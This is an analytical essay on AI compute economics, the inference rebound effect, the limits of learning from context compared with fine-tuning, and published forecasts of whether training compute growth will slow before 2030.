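Longer contexts can easily use more compute than that. Epoch AI estimated that all of Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 chips at the end of 2025, running Kimi K2.6, could generate 20 billion output tokens a second if each request had 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output. With 25,000 tokens of input they could generate 6 billion, and with 128,000 only 500 million. Adding 17,000 input tokens to every 8,000-token request would therefore cut the chips' output by 70%. The estimate assumes each request is processed from scratch, so caching would prevent part of the loss.

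Business customers are also shifting their spending towards inference. According to the technology publisher O'Reilly, organizations using cloud infrastructure designed for AI were expected to spend about $23 billion on inference and $19 billion on training in 2026, the first year in which inference would cost more. The total is less than OpenAI alone has committed to spending on compute, so it must exclude most of what the labs use, and their split could be quite different.

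Agents are the main reason for the shift. A single task can turn into dozens of queries when an agent searches, uses tools, checks its work and starts other agents. Downing reports that agents accounted for 7.3 trillion tokens and people for 1.4 trillion on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models. Quilici and colleagues report that agentic work now makes up most inference traffic, and that OpenAI's business customers began spending more on agents than on ChatGPT in April 2026. Agents also benefit more than other products from playbooks and stored cases, so learning from context would increase the amount of text processed in the part of demand that is already growing fastest.

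### The rebound effect

When lower costs lead people to use more of something, economists call the extra use the rebound effect. The Jevons paradox is the extreme case, in which the extra use outweighs the saving. A new method that halves the compute per task reduces total compute only if people give AI fewer than twice as many tasks as they otherwise would.

Recent efficiency gains haven't reduced total demand for compute. According to Li's figures in Epoch AI's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, each unit of computing capacity could do about 1.8 times as much agentic work as a year earlier. If demand had stayed the same, the industry could have switched off more than 40% of its chips, but it bought many more.

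These figures don't prove that lower costs caused the growth. Models also got much better, and people would have wanted more of them even at constant prices. Elasticity, the usual measure of the effect of price, is roughly the percentage by which use rises when the price falls by 1%. If it is above 1, lower prices increase total spending.

The number of tokens processed, both at Google and worldwide, has been growing about tenfold a year, according to Epoch AI. If spending across the industry grew three- to fourfold, as at OpenAI and Anthropic, then spending per token fell by a factor of 2.5 to 3.3. If lower prices explain all of the extra use, the elasticity of demand is 1.9 to 2.5. If they explain only half of the growth on a logarithmic scale, it is about 1.0 to 1.3, which is still enough to cancel the whole saving. This estimate is too crude to settle the matter, because it mixes figures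 from different companies and the spending includes training. But on these figures, cheaper use would save much compute only if lower prices explained well under half of the growth.

Company budgets can produce the same result. Epoch AI cites reports that some of Apple's software engineers can spend up to $300 a day on tokens. That buys about 5 million output tokens from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, or 25 million from Kimi K2.6. An engineer who spends the full allowance on either model gets five times as many tokens from Kimi K2.6, but the company saves no money.

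The clearest evidence comes from usage limits. In 2026, Anthropic reduced customers' quotas at peak hours and offered incentives to use its models at other times. A company does this when customers want more than its chips can supply. If learning without retraining freed a third of those chips, Anthropic could raise the quotas, and customers would use most of the freed capacity straight away. Another lab could also rent any chips Anthropic gave up. OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, faster than the industry's as a whole, according to Epoch AI.

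The gap between supply and demand may be widening. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the world's capacity for inference was growing 3.4-fold a year for a model of fixed size, while demand was growing tenfold. At those rates, demand grows almost threefold a year relative to supply, which would cancel out a one-off saving of 2.5- to 3.5-fold, the range Sarukkai and colleagues found, in 10 to 14 months.

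The demand figure is the weaker of the two, because it counts all tokens equally, including those from very small models. Epoch AI also estimated demand from usage per person. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month, or roughly a million output tokens per person per day. If every software engineer who uses AI daily used between that amount and what the Apple allowance would buy from Kimi K2.6, they would need 200 million to 4 billion output tokens a second. The chips available at the end of 2025 could supply that with short inputs, but would struggle with inputs of 128,000 tokens. Whether there is a shortage therefore depends largely on how much context people use, and learning from context would increase that.

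Epoch AI expects shortages to raise the price of the largest models and push everyday users towards smaller ones. It also points out that a small model that matches last year's large one replaces some of the larger model's use, but also makes AI worth using for tasks that were previously too expensive.

This growth can't continue if people run out of useful work for AI. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) estimates how many agents could run on the hardware that projected HBM shipments from 2025 to 2027 would allow. Agents using today's most capable models around the clock would work as many hours as 140 million to 700 million full-time employees. That means roughly 33 million to 170 million agents running at once, since a week has 168 hours and a working week about 40. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the same hardware could run 1.9 billion. For comparison, the United States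 has about 100 million knowledge workers.

These are upper limits, since training and research will take some of the chips and late data centres will leave others idle. But they make a glut conceivable. Li and Bye calculate that if only 20% of the compute served paying customers at current prices, it would bring in $2.6 trillion to $5.3 trillion a year. AI companies' revenue would reach only about $1 trillion a year by the end of 2027 even if it kept growing fivefold annually.

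A reader, Duane McMullen, objected that prices have been halving every quarter. If that continued until the end of 2027, companies would earn only $80 billion to $170 billion a year for the same work, and would have to sell 6 to 12 times as much of it to reach $1 trillion. They could partly avoid this by selling better models at higher prices. Otherwise, the revenue meant to repay the industry's lenders depends on lower prices causing a very large increase in use. A method that made AI cheaper without increasing its use would save compute but leave the owners of data centres with chips they couldn't pay for.

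## What can learning without retraining not do?

The cost comparisons so far assumed that context can improve a model as much as training can, but that depends on what the model has to learn. The refund agent may need a new fact, such as the approval rule. It may only need to use an existing ability the way the company wants, such as writing refusals in the company's format. Or it may need an ability it doesn't have, such as recognizing a new kind of fraud from thousands of past transactions.

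Chlon and Huang (2026), in *When Thoughts Become Memory*, derive a formula that helps to separate these cases. It holds both for data in a model's context and for data that fine-tuning has written into the weights:

average gain = information stored + prior repair − decoding loss

A gain of one bit means the model assigns the right answer twice the probability it did before. Prior repair is the gain from correcting the model's general expectations, such as what format an answer should have. Even examples that contain nothing about the question can provide it. The decoding loss is the gain a model misses because it uses its memory imperfectly.

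Roughly, a new fact adds information, while a model often gets better at using an ability it already has because its prior is repaired. If the model lacks the necessary ability, its decoding loss is large, and more text won't necessarily reduce it.

### New facts

Context is a good way to supply a single fact. In *Can Language Models Learn While They Think?*, Saka (2026) asked the open model Qwen3-4B questions about made-up facts. The model answered 76% correctly with the fact in its prompt and 2% without it.

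Real work usually requires many new facts at once. *CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang et al., 2026) tested how well models handle this with 1,899 tasks based on 500 sets of material that experts had invented, altered or taken from obscure sources. Without the material, a model solved less than 1% of the tasks. With it, ten leading models from 2025 solved 17.2% on average, and the best, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7%.

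The scoring is harsh because an answer has to meet every requirement on a list, and the lists average 16.6 requirements. A model with a 92% chance of meeting each requirement independently would solve only about a quarter of such tasks. All ten models predate the rapid improvement of 2026, so current ones would probably score higher.

Still, the errors show that a model can follow one part of a document and miss another. In one task, a user wanted to use a function that bypassed the safety checks to launch a delivery drone. Gemini 3 Pro saw that the drone's manual contained no such function and refused to use it. But the alternative it wrote left out the mandatory function for requesting airspace and did not fill in the drone's number or destination. The refund agent could similarly read about request_approval and then leave it out of a longer procedure.

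Better organization of the material may not help much. *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026) compared twelve methods of learning from context on the same benchmark and found only limited gains over giving the model all the material directly. Missing information wasn't the problem, since 95.5% of the requirements came from the task or the material.

Saka also tried writing facts into the weights by training a model 20 times on each sentence. With 100 facts, a larger model, Qwen3.8-27B, correctly answered 78% of rephrased questions that kept the plain question-and-answer layout used in training, compared with 53% when the fact was in its prompt. But the training had tied the facts to that layout, so in an ordinary chat format the model recalled only 30% from its weights, compared with 80% from its prompt.

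Writing new facts into the weights also damaged other abilities. After Saka wrote 30 facts into Qwen3-4B, its score on school mathematics fell from 86.5% to 48.5%. Most of the drop came from answers in the wrong format, but with more lenient marking the score still fell by 14 points. In-cell learning had the same problem. Chlon and Huang explain that this is hard to avoid because full fine-tuning adds no storage, so new data has to share the weights with everything the model already knows.

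### Better use of an existing ability

Prompting and fine-tuning can be almost interchangeable when a task only requires selecting among abilities the model already has. For instance, examples in a prompt can help even when their answers are random, because they show the format and the range of possible answers.

Saka's most successful experiment was of this kind. The model had to judge whether sets of three integers followed a hidden rule. Saka first trained it on a sentence stating the rule. It could then recite the rule perfectly, but its judgments were no better than chance.

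Saka then put the rule in the prompt, recorded the model's judgments on fresh examples, and trained a LoRA add-on to reproduce them without the rule. The score was the probability that the model ranked a case that fits the rule higher than one that doesn't, so 0.5 is chance. Qwen3-8B scored 0.83 with the add-on and 0.84 with the rule in its prompt. Qwen3.5-9B scored 0.88 both ways. Its mathematics score hardly changed.

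Training this way makes the prompt unnecessary, but it doesn't make the model better at applying the rule, because the model learns to copy its own prompted judgments.

### Abilities the model lacks

It is hard to prove that a model lacks an ability, because a better prompt might bring it out. In *OpenAI's Yann Dubois*, a 2026 interview transcript from The Transcript Desk, Dubois, who co-leads a post-training team at OpenAI, says one could argue that a model trained on the whole internet already has every capability in latent form. But he also credits the greatly expanded use of reinforcement learning with new functional abilities, such as checking and correcting an answer. If no prompt can bring out a latent ability, users are no better off than if the model lacked it.

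Saka ran a small test of this on CaseHOLD, where a model must pick the correct legal holding for a citation. Qwen3-8B scored 69% with no examples and 66.5% with a few in its prompt. Training on the model's own judgments didn't help either. Training a LoRA add-on on 1,024 correctly labelled cases raised the score to 77.5%, which is 17 more correct answers out of 200 than with no examples. But the comparison favours training, because the prompt contained far fewer cases. A long prompt with all 1,024 might have closed some of the gap.

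On CL-bench, models did worst when they had to work out a pattern from data or reason within a simulated environment. They solved 11.8% of these tasks on average, about 6 percentage points less than when the material stated the rules. This hints at the same limit, as does GEPA's one loss to reinforcement learning, which was on competition mathematics.

Context may still be able to supply a new skill, but the evidence for that is much weaker than the evidence that it can supply facts and instructions.

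### Sharma's theorem

*Eliciting Fine-Tuned Transformer Capabilities via Inference-Time Techniques* (Sharma, 2025) offers a proof that seems to remove these limits. According to the theorem, the right prompt can make a base model approximate any model made from it by supervised fine-tuning, so that the probabilities the two models give to any set of outputs differ by at most any chosen ε > 0.

Sharma makes three assumptions:

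1. The base model has unlimited context and computing resources.
2. With those resources, it can simulate any computer program.
3. The user has the data used for fine-tuning.

Fine-tuning is a computation on a finite dataset, so some program can reproduce the fine-tuned model's answers, and we assume the base model can simulate that program. The user puts the dataset in the prompt as worked examples, and the model infers the task from them. For typical tasks, the error shrinks with the square root of the number of examples, so cutting the error by a factor of ten takes a hundred times as many examples.

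The theorem's second assumption is its weak point, because it assumes much of what the theorem needs to prove. Earlier mathematical results show that a transformer with suitably chosen weights can simulate any program, but not that a particular pretrained model, whose weights are already fixed, can do so, or that a list of examples would make it run the right program.

With limited context and only partial access to the data, the maximum error in Sharma's analysis becomes ε + η. More examples reduce ε. Sharma assumes that η, the error from the model's imperfect in-context learning, is small. If a model can't learn the task from examples, η stays large however many it gets. Sharma acknowledges that base models may lack specialized knowledge.

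Sharma calculates that, even without η, matching a fine-tuned model's next-token probabilities in 100 different contexts, with an error of 0.1 and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, could take 4.6 billion examples. At one token each, they would fill a million-token context window 4,600 times.

A second formula covers limited context, where the system picks examples similar to each query. Ignoring constant factors, a 100-token answer would need about 500,000 examples, whose answers alone would total 50 million tokens. These are worst cases, and carefully selected examples may work with far fewer. Sharma suggests that 30 well-chosen examples could nearly match fine-tuning on 50,000 for sorting customer-support requests, but reports no experiment.

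The theorem is most practical for simple classification, where about 500 examples are enough for a linear rule at the same error of 0.1, provided that the model can learn such rules from context. But the theorem covers only supervised fine-tuning of the same base model, so it gives no reason to think that context could replace pretraining a larger one.

### Updating the weights during use

If a document is too long for the context, a model could train on it while reading it. Saka tested this with a very simple form of test-time training. After each chunk of 128 tokens, the program took one gradient step on next-token prediction, updating one matrix in each layer in the last quarter of the model. The model had access to only the last 2,048 tokens, and the program restored the original weights after each document.

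The updates made the models better at predicting text, reducing the loss across whole books by 5% to 8% in Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen3-4B and Google's Gemma-4-E4B. On 20 books, extending Qwen3-1.7B's short context to 32,000 tokens lowered its loss from 3.093 to 3.091, while keeping the short context and adding the updates lowered it to 2.922.

But the models couldn't recall what they had read. The table shows how often Qwen3-4B answered correctly. RULER and BABILong test whether a model can find and use information in a long text, and CounterFact tests recall of a single made-up fact.

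| Test | All the text in context | Last 2,048 tokens only | Last 2,048 tokens, after training on all the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| RULER, 4,000 tokens | 84% | 32% | 31% |
| RULER, 16,000 tokens | 81% | 18% | 18% |
| BABILong, 16,000 tokens | 39% | 11% | 12% |
| CounterFact | 76% | 2% | 2% |

Saka concludes that the updates adapted the model to each book's vocabulary and style, not its content. This also suggests that loss alone is not enough to judge such methods.

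The benefit also depended on the model's design. Qwen3.5-4B and Qwen3.8-27B gained less than 1%, probably because most of their attention layers already keep a running summary that changes with every token. Two diffusion models, which fill in masked words instead of generating text from left to right, gained 8% to 20%.

These were ordinary models that had not been prepared to change their own weights. In-Place Test-Time Training, which uses extra training to prepare a model, did improve recall of long texts. A model may need to be trained to learn from its updates.

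### Limits of context and memory

A context window eventually fills up. Chlon and Huang measured the effect of this limit in a tiny transformer with about 100,000 parameters that learned simple numerical relationships from examples. When all the examples fitted in the window, learning from context beat fine-tuning by 2.7 to 7.0 bits. With more examples, learning from context stopped improving because it could use only the last 8 or 16, while fine-tuning kept getting better. Fine-tuning was ahead once there were 16 times as many examples as the window could hold. The ratio may be very different for large models, but any method that reads a fixed amount of text will eventually stop benefiting from more data.

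Models also perform worse on long inputs, even when the inputs fit in the context window. On CL-bench, Claude Opus 4.5's success rate was more than 20 points lower on inputs of over 120,000 tokens than on inputs of under 15,000. Part of that gap may exist because the longer tasks were harder in other ways. The effect of length can be small for simple searches. Qwen3-4B's score on RULER fell by only 3 points when the text became four times as long.

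Stored memories can also lose the reasons behind a decision. In *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) describes how Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, summarized long sessions to free up space. It would later undo an improvement that he and the agent had worked hard on, because the summary left out the reason for it. Repeated summaries can turn small losses into large ones. Patel says the agent made a summary every 30 minutes. If each one kept 95% of the important details, to take an illustrative rate, only 44% would be left after an eight-hour day.

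A more careful system keeps separate entries, as ACE does. But it can save a wrong lesson if nobody checks its answers, and that lesson affects every later task that uses it.

Lessons also tend to stay where the agent learned them. If one customer's agent finds a better way to handle refunds, other customers don't benefit unless someone copies the lesson into their agents' memories. Dubois points out that permissions and privacy make such sharing difficult even within a single company. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel mentions researcher Beren Millidge's suggestion that many specialized agents could bring what they learn back to one central model. The central model would learn from them in batches through distillation, a form of training.

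### The continual-learning debate

Continual learning means building up knowledge and skill from experience after deployment, as an employee does on the job. Patel thinks the lack of it is a huge problem. He compares current methods to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after the first mistake and giving the next student written instructions. In his experience, a model can learn his taste while they write an essay together, but loses what it learned when the session ends. In June 2025, he gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn white-collar jobs as easily as people do.

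In his second essay, he cites the labs' own spending as evidence. They pay for environments where models practice using web browsers and spreadsheets, and he argues that this would be pointless if models could soon learn such skills on the job.

The break-even calculations suggest that teaching a widely used skill once costs less than having every copy of a model learn it separately. Patel considers this argument, but argues that most jobs also depend on many small skills specific to one workplace. A biologist told him that her work included deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a type of immune cell. A lab could train a model to do this, but would need another training run for the next small task. Patel expects human-level continual learning to take another 5 to 10 years.

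Dubois broadly agrees about the problem. He says a model may be more useful than most new employees on its first day, but its usefulness then stays mostly constant while people improve. Matt Turck, the podcast's host, calls continual learning one of AI's big unsolved problems, and Dubois says, "I don't think we've quite cracked it yet." When ChatGPT came out, Dubois expected OpenAI to solve it quickly, and he doesn't fully understand why it is taking so long. He thinks enough resources would solve it.

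His description is a little too pessimistic for some tasks. ACE's gains on AppWorld show that a model can become more useful with experience when the software reports errors clearly. But AppWorld is only one set of simulated tasks, which is very different from months in a job.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, thinks the labs are already on the right path to continual learning. In a 2026 podcast interview, transcribed by Ernest in *Decomposing OpenAI's Chief Scientist on Continual Learning*, he says it is "really the thing that we're building". He attributes the excitement about GPT-3 in 2020 to its ability to learn in context, and he thinks OpenAI has made the most progress on continual learning by scaling pretraining and reinforcement learning. He considers in-context learning much more data-efficient than reinforcement learning and expects it to improve a lot, but he thinks new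 ideas will also be needed.

Others doubt that a breakthrough is necessary. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, calls Patel's complaint a systems problem. He expected companies to manage context better in 2026, and in-context learning to feel like rapid adaptation by 2027. Mowshowitz replies in *dwarkesh patel on continual learning* that current models would be transformational even without continual learning, because people would build around what the models can do. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* argues that a solution that changes the weights may be closer than people assume.

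Anthropic's leaders have sounded the most confident. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* quotes chief executive Dario Amodei as saying the problem may be "not as difficult as it seems". Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted a satisfying solution in 2026, but there is little sign of one so far. In August, Hou and colleagues still described large gaps in the research, and in October, Saka found in experiments that storing even a few facts could damage a model.

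Much of the disagreement is about whether better use of context will eventually amount to learning on the job. In-context learning has already improved a great deal, which supports Pachocki's view. Patel's objection is strongest for skills that are hard to write down, which a longer context may not help a model learn.

### Do stronger models learn better from context?

If Pachocki is right, learning without retraining depends on continued training. Several small comparisons support him. In Saka's hidden-rule game, models of different sizes had to identify the rule from eight observations. Qwen3-1.7B found it in 60% of games, the 4-billion-parameter model in 68% and the 8-billion-parameter model in 76%. A perfect reasoner would have found it in 90%. The gaps could partly be luck because there were only 50 games, but the larger models also judged individual observations more accurately.

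The same experiment showed that extra context can sometimes make up for a smaller model. With 16 observations instead of 8, the 4-billion-parameter model also reached 76%. It used roughly the same compute, because it had half the parameters but processed twice as many observations.

Size seems to matter more when a model has to combine information. When the prompt contained a made-up fact, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3.8-27B both scored 76%. But the larger model scored 67% on BABILong, compared with 39% for the smaller one, and 81% compared with 31% on HotpotQA, which requires facts from several passages. The larger model is also newer and has a different design, so size may not explain all of the difference.

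The evidence is less clear for frontier models. On CL-bench, GPT-5.1 ignored relevant material in 55% of its failures, compared with 66% for the two weakest models. But all ten models often misused material they had noticed. GPT-5.2 also solved fewer tasks than the older GPT-5.1, so newer models are not always better at learning from context.

Weak models can fail to use much of the information in their prompts. Chlon and Huang gave GPT-2, a model from 2019, four passages of Shakespeare that fitted easily in its context. A copy fine-tuned on only those passages predicted further passages better than the prompted model by 0.35 to 0.55 bits per token, which means it gave the correct token a probability about 27% to 46% higher on average.

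Training can improve this ability directly. *Understanding Contextual Recall in Transformers* (2026) describes a model that had learned facts from sentences with clear grammatical cues. Fine-tuning taught it to infer from examples which kind of fact to supply. It could then do the same for subjects left out of the fine-tuning, using facts it had already learned about them.

Careless fine-tuning often weakens in-context learning, according to *Contrast Matters* (2026). Training with random examples in the context teaches a model to ignore them, while training only with very similar examples teaches it to copy their answers blindly. A mixture of the two avoids both problems. A company that fine-tunes its refund agent could therefore make it worse at following new instructions.

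Weaker models sometimes gain more from context because they have more to learn. In the experiment by Sarukkai and colleagues, examples helped the cheap student model far more than the stronger teacher on household tasks. The examples came from the teacher, so someone still has to train a strong model before context can spread its abilities to cheaper ones.

Stored lessons may even make the next training run more valuable. A company can keep its agents' notes and playbooks when it switches models. If the new model is better at using them, the company gains from that as well as from the model's own abilities. That gives labs another reason to keep training larger models.

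## Will scaling slow or stop by 2030?

Labs want to keep training larger models, but they may not be able to sustain the current rate of compute growth until 2030. People use "the end of scaling" to mean three different things: compute grows more slowly, compute stops growing, or models stop improving regardless of compute. Published forecasts of a slowdown mostly concern slower growth in compute, and none discussed here predicts that models will stop improving.

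Forecasters also measure growth in different quantities. Compute for the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year and OpenAI's total compute about fourfold a year, while the world's stock of AI chips grew threefold in 2025. A lab can therefore keep enlarging its training runs for a while after growth in its total compute slows, by giving them a larger share of its chips.

### The 2024 projection

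In 2024, Epoch AI estimated that training compute was growing fourfold a year and examined whether this could continue until 2030. It concluded that a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible by then. That is 10,000 times the compute of GPT-4, roughly the same increase as from GPT-2 to GPT-4. The projection covered only technical feasibility and left open whether anyone would pay the hundreds of billions of dollars required.

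It estimated the largest run that each constraint would allow in 2030.

| Constraint | Largest possible run in 2030 |
|---|---|
| Power at a single campus (1 to 5 gigawatts) | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP |
| Power at several linked US sites (2 to 45 gigawatts) | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ FLOP |
| Chip manufacturing | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ FLOP |
| Data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² FLOP |
| Latency | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² FLOP |

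The ranges for power, chips and data all start below 2 × 10²⁹, so an outcome at the low end of any one of them would make the projected run impossible.

The projection also relied on large gains in efficiency. The run would use 5,000 times the compute of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, whose training chips needed 27 megawatts. Epoch AI expected chips to do four times as much work per watt by 2030, a switch to 8-bit arithmetic to double that, and training runs to last three times as long. Together these changes would cut the power needed by a factor of 24, to about 6 gigawatts.

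At first, training compute grew almost exactly as Epoch AI had assumed. Grok 4 used 25 times as much compute as GPT-4 and was released 28 months later, a growth rate of 4.0-fold a year. But a year after its release, Grok 4's training run was still the largest known. If nobody has trained a model with more compute by the end of 2026, compute will have to grow 4.5-fold a year for four years to reach 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2030. An undisclosed run of about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP would return growth to the fourfold trend.

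Plans for power have grown faster than Epoch AI assumed. It expected American AI data centres to have about 30 gigawatts by 2030, with the largest company controlling about 10. OpenAI now forecasts internally that it will have "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027, about as much as Epoch AI expected the largest company to have three years later, though companies often miss such plans.

### The case for continued growth

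Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a 2025 report commissioned by Google DeepMind, went further and forecast that growth would probably continue. It projects that the largest models of 2030 will use 1,000 times the compute of the largest models of 2025 and be trained on clusters costing about $200 billion. With Grok 4 as the baseline, that would be a training run of 5 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

Epoch AI's report extends recent trends unless there is an obvious reason for them to break. It considered investors losing confidence, strict regulation, and shortages of chips or energy, and found none compelling enough to expect a break before 2030. The report assumed that lab revenues would keep tripling every year, but so far they have grown faster, with Anthropic's growing tenfold in 2025.

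The report also contains a reason to doubt that the trend can last much beyond 2030. In 2025, a frontier training run used about 2.5% of the world's AI computing capacity while it was under way. Epoch AI expected training runs to grow four- to fivefold a year and capacity only 2.3-fold. At those rates, one run would need a quarter of the world's capacity by late 2028 or late 2029. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had only 10% to 15% of the world's capacity for all its work. If capacity instead keeps tripling every year, as it did in 2025, a run would not need a quarter of it until 2030 at the earliest. Longer runs would delay this further, since they need fewer chips at once.

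### Larger clusters take longer to build

In another 2025 analysis, Epoch AI argued that growth in compute would probably slow soon. Investors don't know what a much larger model will earn, so they are unlikely to pay for a thousandfold increase in compute all at once. They would rather pay for a tenfold increase, see how the resulting products sell and then decide on the next increase. They wait longer for those sales results when the cluster is larger.

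| What the lab needs | Investment | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Its own chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
| A new data centre | $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
| A very large data centre or a power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
| A major upgrade to a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| A new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

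Epoch AI's best guess was that each tenfold increase in a lab's compute adds about a year to the wait. OpenAI had more than $15 billion worth of compute in 2025, growing 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, a trillion-dollar cluster would arrive around 2030, but the longer waits would delay it until about 2035. The size of the effect is uncertain. Later in the same analysis, Epoch AI assumes an added delay of eight months and says it could be four.

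This forecast concerns a lab's total compute. Epoch AI thought labs could still enlarge their training runs fivefold a year for another year or two by using a bigger share of their chips.

OpenAI's spending has not slowed yet. Epoch AI reports that the company's $50 billion compute budget for 2026 is triple its 2025 spending, compared with 2.2-fold growth in the forecast. Some projects are also moving faster than Epoch AI expected. In 2025 it thought Meta's Hyperion site would take until late 2029 or 2030, about two years later than it expects now. xAI built the first stage of its Colossus data centre in 122 days.

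Still, a company can build a data centre quickly only if it can get the components. The memory shortage fits Epoch AI's argument well, because new production lines take years to build. Local opposition could add delays. American voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures in November 2026, according to Constantin (2026) in the *Stanford AI100 report*.

### When budgets stop growing

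Vladimir Nesov (2025), in *Slowdown After 2028*, expects money to run out first. By his count, training GPT-4 took about 24,000 Nvidia A100 chips in 2022, and the frontier models of 2024 took about 100,000 H100s. For 2026, he expected OpenAI to have 400,000 to 500,000 Blackwell chips at a site in Abilene, Texas. On these figures, the computing speed of a training system rises 160-fold over four years, or 3.55-fold a year.

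Better chips explain only a small part of that. Nesov estimates that computing power per dollar improves about 1.4-fold a year, with larger budgets accounting for the rest. The training systems of 2024 cost $4 billion to $5 billion, and he put the cost of Abilene at $22 billion to $28 billion. If the cost keeps rising at that rate, a training system will cost $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030. Nesov considers $140 billion just about plausible, but he doubts that anyone would spend $770 billion unless AI had become a transformative commercial success by then.

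Once budgets level off, compute can grow only as fast as chips improve. Nesov expects training compute to rise 2,000-fold between 2022 and 2028, or 3.55-fold a year, which means doubling in under seven months. He describes the later growth, at 1.4-fold a year, as 3.7 times slower, because doubling would then take about two years. He expects the next 2,000-fold increase to take until about 2050.

Growth would be 3.2 times slower instead if chips improved 1.49-fold a year, which is Epoch AI's newer estimate. A commenter on Nesov's post calculated a slightly smaller slowdown from the supply of chips. If factories produce 1.3 times as much silicon each year and each square millimetre does 1.2 times as much work, compute grows 1.56-fold a year, or 2.8 times slower than now. Another commenter expected Nvidia's large profit margins to shrink, which would make chips cheaper. Nesov replied that even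 a 60% cut in the cost of a training system would save less than three of the 22 years.

Based on known construction plans, training systems could fall behind this trend before budgets level off. Nesov's $140 billion system for 2028 would have the computing power of about 15 million H100s, four times what Epoch AI expects Hyperion to have at the start of that year. A lab could make up the difference only by linking several large sites, or by using a much larger site that outsiders don't know about yet, if someone builds one.

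Nesov also expects a shortage of text, because mixture-of-experts models need more of it. A model that activates only one in 32 of its parameters makes the best use of compute when it is trained on about six times as many tokens per active parameter as an ordinary network. He estimates that a training run of 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP would ideally use 400 trillion tokens, and one of 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP would use 1,400 trillion. Epoch AI estimates that the supply in 2030 will be between 400 trillion and 20,000 trillion tokens, so the text might run out with the next generation of models or last well beyond 2030.

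### The leading labs' share of the world's chips

OpenAI and Anthropic have been able to grow faster than the chip industry because they started with a small share of its output. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the two labs had 15% to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. Together with xAI and the AI labs inside Google and Meta, they probably still had less than half. Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI compute, but its frontier lab, Google DeepMind, probably used a little less than half of that. Much of the rest served cloud customers, as well as systems such as video and ad recommendation.

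A lab can therefore expand without adding to the world's supply of chips, by taking over compute that others were using. In 2026, Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year to rent part of xAI's Colossus 2 and all of Colossus 1, which has the capacity of about 300,000 H100s.

Epoch AI illustrates how long this could go on. If OpenAI and Anthropic together have 20% of the world's compute and quadruple their own every year while the world's total triples, their share grows by a third each year. It reaches 27% after one year, 36% after two, 47% after three and 63% after four. It passes 80% in early 2031, shortly before the end of the fifth year.

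If the other leading labs grow just as fast, the limit comes sooner. Five labs that together started with 45% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025 would need 100% before the end of 2028. Epoch AI warns that two years of data on OpenAI and one on the industry are too little to establish stable trends, so these dates are only illustrations.

Once the labs use most of the world's compute, their compute can grow only as fast as the total. For it to keep quadrupling each year, the total would have to quadruple too. With chips improving 1.49-fold a year, the industry's capital expenditure (capex) would have to grow 2.7-fold a year. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, it would reach $2.7 trillion in 2028, $7.2 trillion in 2029 and $19 trillion in 2030, more than half of American GDP. Epoch AI concludes that this could happen only if AI greatly accelerated economic growth.

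OpenAI's plans imply slightly slower growth. The company expects to have "low double-digit" gigawatts of power capacity at the end of 2027. If that means 12 gigawatts, its capacity would grow 2.5-fold a year, down from threefold a year in 2024 and 2025. Because chips are also improving, its computing power would grow a little over threefold a year instead of fourfold.

### Could compute stop growing?

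Compute would keep growing for years even if spending stopped rising. The world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, so two-thirds of what existed at the end of the year was new. If companies spent the same amount the following year on chips that delivered 1.49 times as much computing power per dollar, they would add about as much computing power as already existed, doubling the stock. The stock would grow 1.7-fold in the second year of flat spending and 1.6-fold in the third, before subtracting chips that wear out.

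The stock of computing power would stop growing only if companies bought no more than they retired. If chips last five years and sales of computing power have grown 2.5-fold a year, retiring chips have only about 1% of the capacity of new ones, so purchases would have to fall by about 99%. An ordinary financial crash would probably not cause a drop that large, though a war or a government ban might.

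Growth in the largest training run is much easier to stop, because a lab can decide not to train a bigger model, as OpenAI apparently did for a time after GPT-4.5. A lab might also find that its next chips are better used for RL or serving customers.

### Would models stop improving?

Slower growth in compute would not by itself stop progress. Epoch AI sees "no reason to expect a progress 'wall'" around 2029, because the stock of chips would keep growing and improving, and companies could keep developing new models with the compute they had.

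Headlines about the latest report from Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100) gave a bleaker impression. Every five years, AI100 asks a panel of experts to assess the field. The Next Web's headline about the 10 November 2026 report described scaling as "running out of road".

The panel's own conclusion is narrower. According to Smith (2026), in *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream*, one of the report's twelve main points is that scaling "is running into data and compute constraints", which is shifting the frontier towards reasoning and more compute at inference. Another is that the next five years should be as surprising as the last five if the current pace continues. Constantin adds that the panel considers new high-quality data scarce and the compute for frontier models too expensive. It expects the next advances to come from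 better algorithms, smaller models and more time to reason.

The point about data agrees with Nesov's. The point about cost is harder to reconcile with OpenAI and Anthropic increasing their compute spending three- to fourfold a year. More reasoning at inference also takes compute, so labs would still need the chips but use them differently. The report also came out twelve days before OpenAI's figures on the sharp fall in its pretraining loss.

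AI100 has also been too cautious before. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Goes Mainstream* (2026), panel chair Michael Wooldridge planned to revisit AI100's 2021 predictions in a talk on the report and discuss why experts had underestimated how far scaling would go.

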